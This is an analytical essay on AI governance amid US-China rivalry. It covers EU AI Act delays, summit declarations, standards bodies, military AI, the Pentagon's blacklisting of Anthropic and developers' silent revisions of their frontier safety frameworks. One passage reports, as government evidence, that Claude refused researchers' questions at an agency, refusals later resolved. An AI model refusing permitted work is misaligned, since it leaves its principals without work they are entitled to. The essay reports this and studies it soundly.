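Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and releases a new model every six months. A law adds one month of testing to each release, and the rival faces no such law. If the developer can't start work on the next model until testing ends, it would lose its whole lead after eight releases, or nearly five years. If it can work on the next model during the tests, its lead would shrink by only one month in total. The effect on the lead therefore depends heavily on whether testing delays development or only the release.

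There is little direct evidence on how much AI rules slow developers. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 to verify compliance. These sums are modest, but they are forecasts by the institution that proposed the law, and they do not cover how long compliance takes.

Experience with privacy law gives less support to Abiri's claim that regulation does little harm to innovation. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps presumably misused people's data, but the result is hard to reconcile with that claim. Meta also held back its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 after regulators raised concerns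 about its use of personal data, and launched it there only in March 2025. But Meta kept developing the assistant and offering it elsewhere, so the delay mostly affected European users and did little to slow the company's research.

This evidence suggests that broad rules can greatly reduce the number of products on a market, and that a leading developer is unlikely to lose its position because of a short safety test. Other constraints may matter more. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

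### Rivalry, lobbying and unready standards

The late standards explain much of the European delay. The committee had missed its deadline before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the EU mainly postponed duties that relied on the standards. But the late standards don't explain why the Commission chose not to write common specifications, or why business leaders asked for a two-year pause that also covered duties for general-purpose models.

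Ordinary lobbying explains some of the rest, since manufacturers would want fewer overlapping rules even if China had no AI industry. Siemens was among the main supporters of removing machinery from the AI Act's scope, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which relays a Politico report. The Commission later made the chair of Siemens its unpaid envoy for industrial AI, and the Ombudsman is investigating how the Commission handled the possible conflict of interest. The Omnibus's title in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shows that it amends the EU's machinery law as well as the AI Act.

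Geopolitical rivalry influenced Europe less directly. EU leaders wanted simpler rules partly because they feared falling behind the United States and China, and the US government objected to the code. But delaying the rules for software that screens job applicants does almost nothing to help Europe build frontier models. Rivalry may also have made the EU more protective of its standards. The Commission reportedly left ETSI, another standards body, out of the AI work because it thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence there.

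In the United States, politicians and companies invoked rivalry with China much more openly. Abiri's many quotations show that the argument is common, but not that it changes votes, and the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws almost unanimously despite the argument. Companies also had a commercial reason, unrelated to China, to want a single national rule, because complying with 50 different state laws is expensive.

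The EU's new dates will be a better test of these explanations. If most of the standards are ready well before December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, unready standards can't be the reason.

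## Rivalry in summits, standards bodies and military AI

A country that fears a less careful rival can try to agree on rules with it. Governments have tried this at AI summits, in the international bodies that write technical standards, and in talks on military AI.

### What four summits asked of states

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the EU, signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility to test it. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. This was the first summit's most specific promise on testing, but China, one of the two leading AI powers, was not part of the group.

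At Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU promised to work together on thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign.

The thresholds did not appear at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement that was mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

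| Summit | Testing | Severe risks | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Developers should test frontier models | Warning of catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed, but did not join the smaller group on testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Governments should help develop and share evaluations | Promise to define thresholds | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | No specific promise | General references to safety | Declined | Signed |
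| New Delhi, 2026 | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks | General references to security and trust | Signed | Signed |

More than 80 countries and international organisations signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, partly because it required so little of them. Leading developers separately promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The United States signed, but Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

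The summits' norm on severe risks has eroded, judged by what it requires. Governments promised at Seoul to define thresholds together, but each developer still sets its own. Rivalry explains part of this, since Vance presented the American position as a way to stay ahead. But France and India also had their own reasons to change the subject, since France wanted investment and India wanted developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. Britain refused to sign in Paris because it wanted more attention to security, so its refusal is not evidence of erosion.

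### Who proposes and votes on technical standards

Technical standards can acquire legal effect, which summit declarations lack. Each country has one national body in ISO and IEC, usually made up largely of companies and other experts. A national body can propose a standard, which experts then draft in a committee. The final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's active members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If 30 countries vote, eight votes against are enough to block it.

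The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with more than 190 member states. Companies can join and submit proposals, but only governments vote, and they usually try to decide by consensus. Governments therefore have more control in the ITU than in ISO, which may be why some of them prefer the ITU. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Critics thought the proposals read more like surveillance policy than technical specifications.

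Standards from both places are voluntary, but trade makes them hard to avoid. World Trade Organization rules require countries to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Governments also cite standards in contracts, and some developing countries adopt ITU standards because they lack the resources to write their own. A company whose design becomes the standard can sell existing products in these markets while its rivals redesign theirs, and it may also collect patent fees.

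China has worked hard to gain influence in international standards bodies, and some of its local governments have paid companies for successful proposals. But it does not control these bodies, and Germany and the United States still run more of ISO's committees than China does. Leadership within a committee can also be mixed. An American body runs the secretariat of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, whose first chair worked for Huawei.

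### WAPI, a security standard that became a trade dispute

China's WAPI standard for wireless networks is a precedent for what could happen if countries write competing rules for AI. Early Wi-Fi used encryption that researchers broke in 2001, so China had a legitimate reason to want something better. In 2003 it issued WAPI as a national standard and announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use it by June 2004.

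The encryption algorithm was secret, so foreign engineers couldn't check it for flaws. The government shared it with only 11 Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, and perhaps reveal its own designs. Intel said it would not meet the deadline, and senior American officials protested in writing. At trade talks in April 2004, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

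China then sought international approval for WAPI through ISO and IEC. The IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States, had meanwhile repaired Wi-Fi's security and wanted approval for its own version. In March 2006 the national bodies approved the IEEE's version and rejected WAPI. China appealed, alleging unfair treatment, but lost. Some of its experts had not received American visas in time for a meeting in 2004.

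China could still promote WAPI in its own market. It gave WAPI products preference in government purchasing, and from 2009 it approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhone officially sold there had no Wi-Fi, and Apple added both Wi-Fi and WAPI the next year. WAPI therefore survived in China as an extra feature but hardly spread elsewhere.

Much of the damage to WAPI seems to have come from the secrecy of its encryption algorithm. China published the algorithm in 2006, and ISO accepted it in 2021 as one of several standard ciphers, long after the trade dispute had faded. An AI safety rule could cause a similar dispute if a government required foreign models to pass a secret test at a laboratory with links to domestic developers. Foreign companies could not tell whether the test protected the public or the local industry, and it might well do both. There would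 also be less pressure to settle the dispute, because countries could use incompatible AI tests for years. Incompatible wireless standards cause problems immediately, since a wireless device has to connect to other people's equipment.

### Does the leader in AI set the standards?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 claimed that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. It called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, citing facial recognition standards as an example.

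A lead in AI seems to help most in setting standards that make products work together. In 2024, Anthropic published a method of connecting AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year without governments voting on it. But developers copied that method because it was useful to them, and they have less reason to copy a demanding safety test. The EU has shaped rules abroad without leading in AI, because companies want access to its market. But China's wireless security standard, WAPI, failed internationally even though China had one of the world's largest markets for electronics.

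The belief that the winner of the AI race will write the rules may matter even if it is wrong. It makes winning seem more valuable, and it gives a government that expects to win a reason to put off agreeing on rules until it is further ahead.

### Two readings of China's initiatives

China has made its own proposals for governing AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. By September 2026 China had set up an international body for AI cooperation, according to a reporter's question quoted in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

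On one reading, China is providing a public good. Most countries have few AI researchers and little computing power, and many were not invited to the early discussions of frontier safety. Chinese companies also release capable models that anyone can download. An organisation open to developing countries could give them a say that they would not get from a small group of rich countries.

The other reading is that China is pursuing a competitive strategy. Countries that train their engineers on Chinese systems may keep buying them and vote with China in standards bodies. China's proposals also serve its campaign against American export controls. In a Security Council debate reported by El Balad's *الصين*, China's UN envoy, Fu Cong, argued against technology barriers and against stretching the concept of national security too far.

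These readings are compatible, since a government can gain influence by providing something useful. The United States also combines the two motives when it promotes American AI to its allies. China's willingness to accept rules that would restrain its own developers is a better test of its intentions, and the evidence on that is mixed. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow AI development. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came before everything else. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could change their own goals, and Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

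### The declarations on military AI

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the main AI summits have barely addressed them. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore started a separate summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its declarations, like those of the main summits, are not binding.

| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
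| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

The texts became more specific as support declined. At The Hague, governments mainly agreed that the subject was important. The Seoul document called for humans to stay in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Countries were to share information about their national oversight where national security allowed.

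Neither the United States nor China gave a detailed public reason for declining to sign in 2026. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice governments face over military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The REAIM texts do not solve this dilemma, because they provide no way to detect or punish a breach.

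China agreed with the Netherlands in 2026 to support multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. It has therefore not rejected international rules on military AI altogether, but it gave up little by agreeing, because the two foreign ministers' joint statement did not set limits for any particular weapon.

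### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

With no binding international rules, some limits on military AI came from the companies that supplied it. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in July it signed a contract worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

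The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide what the military does, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also feared that people could die if a model refused instructions during an operation. Anthropic argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government can buy legally.

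In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation went much further than ending a contract, because it stopped other defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

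Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

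On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, and the majority held that this did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence what it would do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would violate its terms. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but it considered this harmless and found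 no retaliation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

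### How procurement can loosen a company's limits

A government that buys AI can weaken a company's safety policy without changing any law. It can write "all lawful uses" into the contract, so that only the law limits how it uses the AI, and the law may permit a lot. Pentagon policy, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise its own policy. A supplier that refuses the clause may lose the contract to one that accepts it.

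Competition between suppliers makes this threat credible. Within hours of the government saying it would stop using Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied those limits largely to existing law and policy, so critics doubted that the limits would restrain the Pentagon as much as Anthropic's terms would have.

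The September ruling adds a stronger penalty. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Even a company that sells mostly to private customers could then lose some of those who also work for the Pentagon.

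Enforcing a norm usually means penalizing those who break it, but in this case the company that kept its restrictions was penalized. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the penalty may still discourage other developers from adopting similar limits or enforcing the ones they have.

Rivalry with other countries was part of the Pentagon's reasoning. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. But rivalry does not explain why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic instead of buying from someone else. Blacklisting also deprived the American military's contractors of one of the best models available, which did not help the United States compete.

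### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not agree on any follow-up. They next discussed AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mechanism gives the dialogue senior leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, but may also expose it to disputes over tariffs or chips.

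After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". Neither text defines an incident or names the officials who would answer a call.

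The two sides wanted somewhat different things from the next meeting. Bessent expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three possible topics: a common definition of severe risk, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. The common definition resembles the promise on thresholds that governments made at Seoul. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposed that the countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

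Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This norm could be important because it would cover more than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden on nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

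UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next formal dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen that month but did not settle what counts as an incident or how to test a model, the subjects officials had planned to take up.

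## How companies revise their own safety commitments

Governments are still discussing what developers must do before releasing a powerful model, so the most detailed rules are mostly ones that developers write for themselves and can change. Several developers changed theirs between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason.

### How a safety framework binds a developer

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly clear example of a developer's if-then commitments. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat counts as High, and OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly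 dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI chooses its own tests, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject that advice, with oversight from a board committee. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

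Vague wording makes a violation even harder to prove. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss a pause.

### Competitor clauses

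A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all made their limits depend partly on what other developers do, but in different ways. The table combines passages quoted by Stelling and colleagues with passages quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies' safety documents change.

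| Developer and version | What the developer looks at | What the wording allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Whether a rival has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Whether its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible | A model that adds nothing unique stays below the threshold |
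| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Whether a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | How much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models | A small addition can help justify deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Whether it has a significant lead | Anthropic can stop delaying a highly capable model once it no longer has one |

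OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because it requires a rival to have released something. When OpenAI introduced the clause, it also said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's version 2 clause could apply while a rival was still developing its model, when outsiders would know much less. DeepMind's wording doesn't require any particular event.

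Even OpenAI's competitor clause depends on information that developers may not have. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. A developer could therefore invoke such a clause because it guessed wrong about a rival's standards.

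These clauses can also spread one developer's decision to weaken its safeguards. Suppose Halden, one of the two invented developers, releases a model with weak safeguards, and Norvale uses its clause to match them. A third developer can now cite two careless rivals, although only Halden chose to be careless. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers could collectively lower their standards this way. They also cite the opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. In the repeated game, such a clause could even help a norm survive by threatening retaliation. But the threat would have to deter Halden from weakening its safeguards, and Halden may not mind if Norvale weakens its own.

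### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than it could meet these requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

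Version 2, from October 2024, weakened the promise and broadened the exception. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Two executives could approve a faster or simpler substitute that gave the same level of assurance. The exception could now apply without an emergency if a rival was at or near one of Anthropic's thresholds and lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then also argue for regulation to the US government.

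Version 2 kept part of the pause commitment. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause the training of certain models until it had ASL-3 security. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month.

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, made the largest changes:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay as needed, but only for a highly capable model and only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
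| Future safeguards | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Argument for safety at that threshold | Anthropic promises to write one | A recommendation to the whole industry |
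| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

Anthropic kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do. It also kept the executive who oversees the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

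Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change in Anthropic's default safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The new policy makes sense for a company that expects to be the only cautious one. But if every developer adopted it, each could wait for the others, and none would introduce the stronger safeguards.

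Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026. Zhu examined the first in full and found that five of its 61 commitments had changed materially. Anthropic had weakened four and added one. In version 3.4, published on 8 July, Anthropic again revised the threshold for automated AI research.

### Protecting model weights from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for weights in 2024:

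- SL1 protects against amateurs.
- SL2 protects against professional hackers who take easy opportunities.
- SL3 protects against criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4 protects against the routine operations of the most capable state hackers.
- SL5 protects against those hackers' top-priority operations.

Anthropic's earlier policy included a future ASL-4 security standard that corresponded to RAND's SL4. Version 3.0 of the policy only recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 security, which it already had in place.

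Anthropic (2026) defends the new approach partly by quoting RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise SL5 alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise on SL4. The better argument is that Anthropic found even ASL-3 security demanding, and a company that went much further on its own could fall behind.

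Rivalry between countries also gives a developer a strong reason to pay for security. A government that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it, so a developer that spends less on security to protect its lead could lose that lead through theft. However, the developer would not suffer all the harm from a theft, because the stolen model might also harm people unconnected to the company.

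### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three main reasons for restructuring its policy. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

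The old policy could also discourage honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required expensive safeguards or a pause. In the new Risk Reports, Anthropic can admit that the risk across the industry is too high without pausing. That may make the reports more candid, but it also makes a bad finding less likely to change what the company does.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third because they considered the collective action problem real and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also noted that Anthropic would largely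 be assessing its own work and that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

The critics' case is mostly about trust. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. If the exception made the promise conditional all along, Anthropic let others overestimate it. Some critics maintain that the promise was firmer than that, in which case Anthropic abandoned it when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. Either way, people have less reason to rely on the company's new promises. This criticism seems fair even if the revision was the best option available in February 2026.

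In the terms used earlier for Norvale's promise, the end of the pause was an open repeal, because Anthropic announced it with a date and reasons. Other parts of the revision were much less open. For example, Anthropic did not mention in its explanation that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards by trying to break them. In August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed its plan to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, saying instead that it "may notify" them.

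DeepMind made similar changes to its safety commitments between February and September 2025. It had said it would update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. In the new version, it said it "may" update them "if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". One threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. DeepMind removed both the figure and the dates, although it said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

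Any of these changes could have an innocent explanation. A company may find that it chose an early threshold badly, or it may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal procedures. But xAI did not explain its changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was weakening its commitments or adapting them for good reasons.

### How much change goes unannounced

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure this problem by collecting the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of every revision. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

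Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the text obliges them, what they disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording alone doesn't count. Each material change falls into one of three groups, depending on what a reader could learn from the developer's account:

- Announced changes, where the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
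- Partially announced changes, where the account identifies the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change.
- Silent changes, where the account doesn't identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account of its changes fails to identify. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partially announced 31, and did not announce 27. The strict rate is therefore 67% (58/86), and the lenient rate is 31% (27/86).

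Developers gave some account of the changes for eight of the 12 pairs. In those eight, 252 of the 392 material changes (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%) were silent by the strict definition, and 118 (30%) were silent by the lenient one.

| Revision | Date | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
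| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
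| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict definition, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. OpenAI, for example, had promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. In 2025 it kept only a discretionary provision on outside evaluation, and it did not include this change among the 12 items in its list of changes.

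Zhu doesn't claim that developers were hiding anything. The people who write these accounts may simply be proud of what they have added.

### Limits of Zhu's figures

The 75% figure leaves out entirely new commitments, of which Zhu found 173. With these included, a little under half of all material changes weakened or removed something. A count also gives a trivial commitment the same weight as a vital one. Nearly all of OpenAI's 2025 changes to existing commitments weakened them, yet AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, particularly on the risks from misaligned models inside the company, though still not much of a commitment.

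Language models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, did much of the coding, so they were rating their own developer as well as its competitors. No other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but when two other Claude models checked a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu's later checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64% but the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, so the lenient rate deserves less confidence.

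The amount of evidence also varies widely by developer. Anthropic has published nine versions, while several developers have published only two. Anthropic's two revisions in the table account for 42% of the material changes used to calculate the silent rates. The share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, so Anthropic alone doesn't explain that result.

The gap between silent weakenings and silent strengthenings is less certain. It nearly disappears under the lenient definition (33% against 30%), and it is based on only 54 strengthenings. The statistical test also treats these as independent, even though many come from the same document. Still, the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions.

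### A duty to list every change

California already requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's code of practice requires a note of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both rules with a general statement. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" when it switched to discussing possible improvements at least every 12 months instead of every six.

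Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would meet most of this requirement. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its two written summaries did not identify two of them by the strict definition. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions but not for the largest, version 3.0.

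The proposal would take little work, because a developer already has both versions. It would not stop a developer from weakening its commitments, and developers might hide an important change among hundreds of trivial edits or dispute what counts as material. But it would make weakening easier to distinguish from adaptation. It would also help when earlier versions are no longer available. Anthropic has withdrawn three versions of a separate document on its legal compliance, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against them.

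### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

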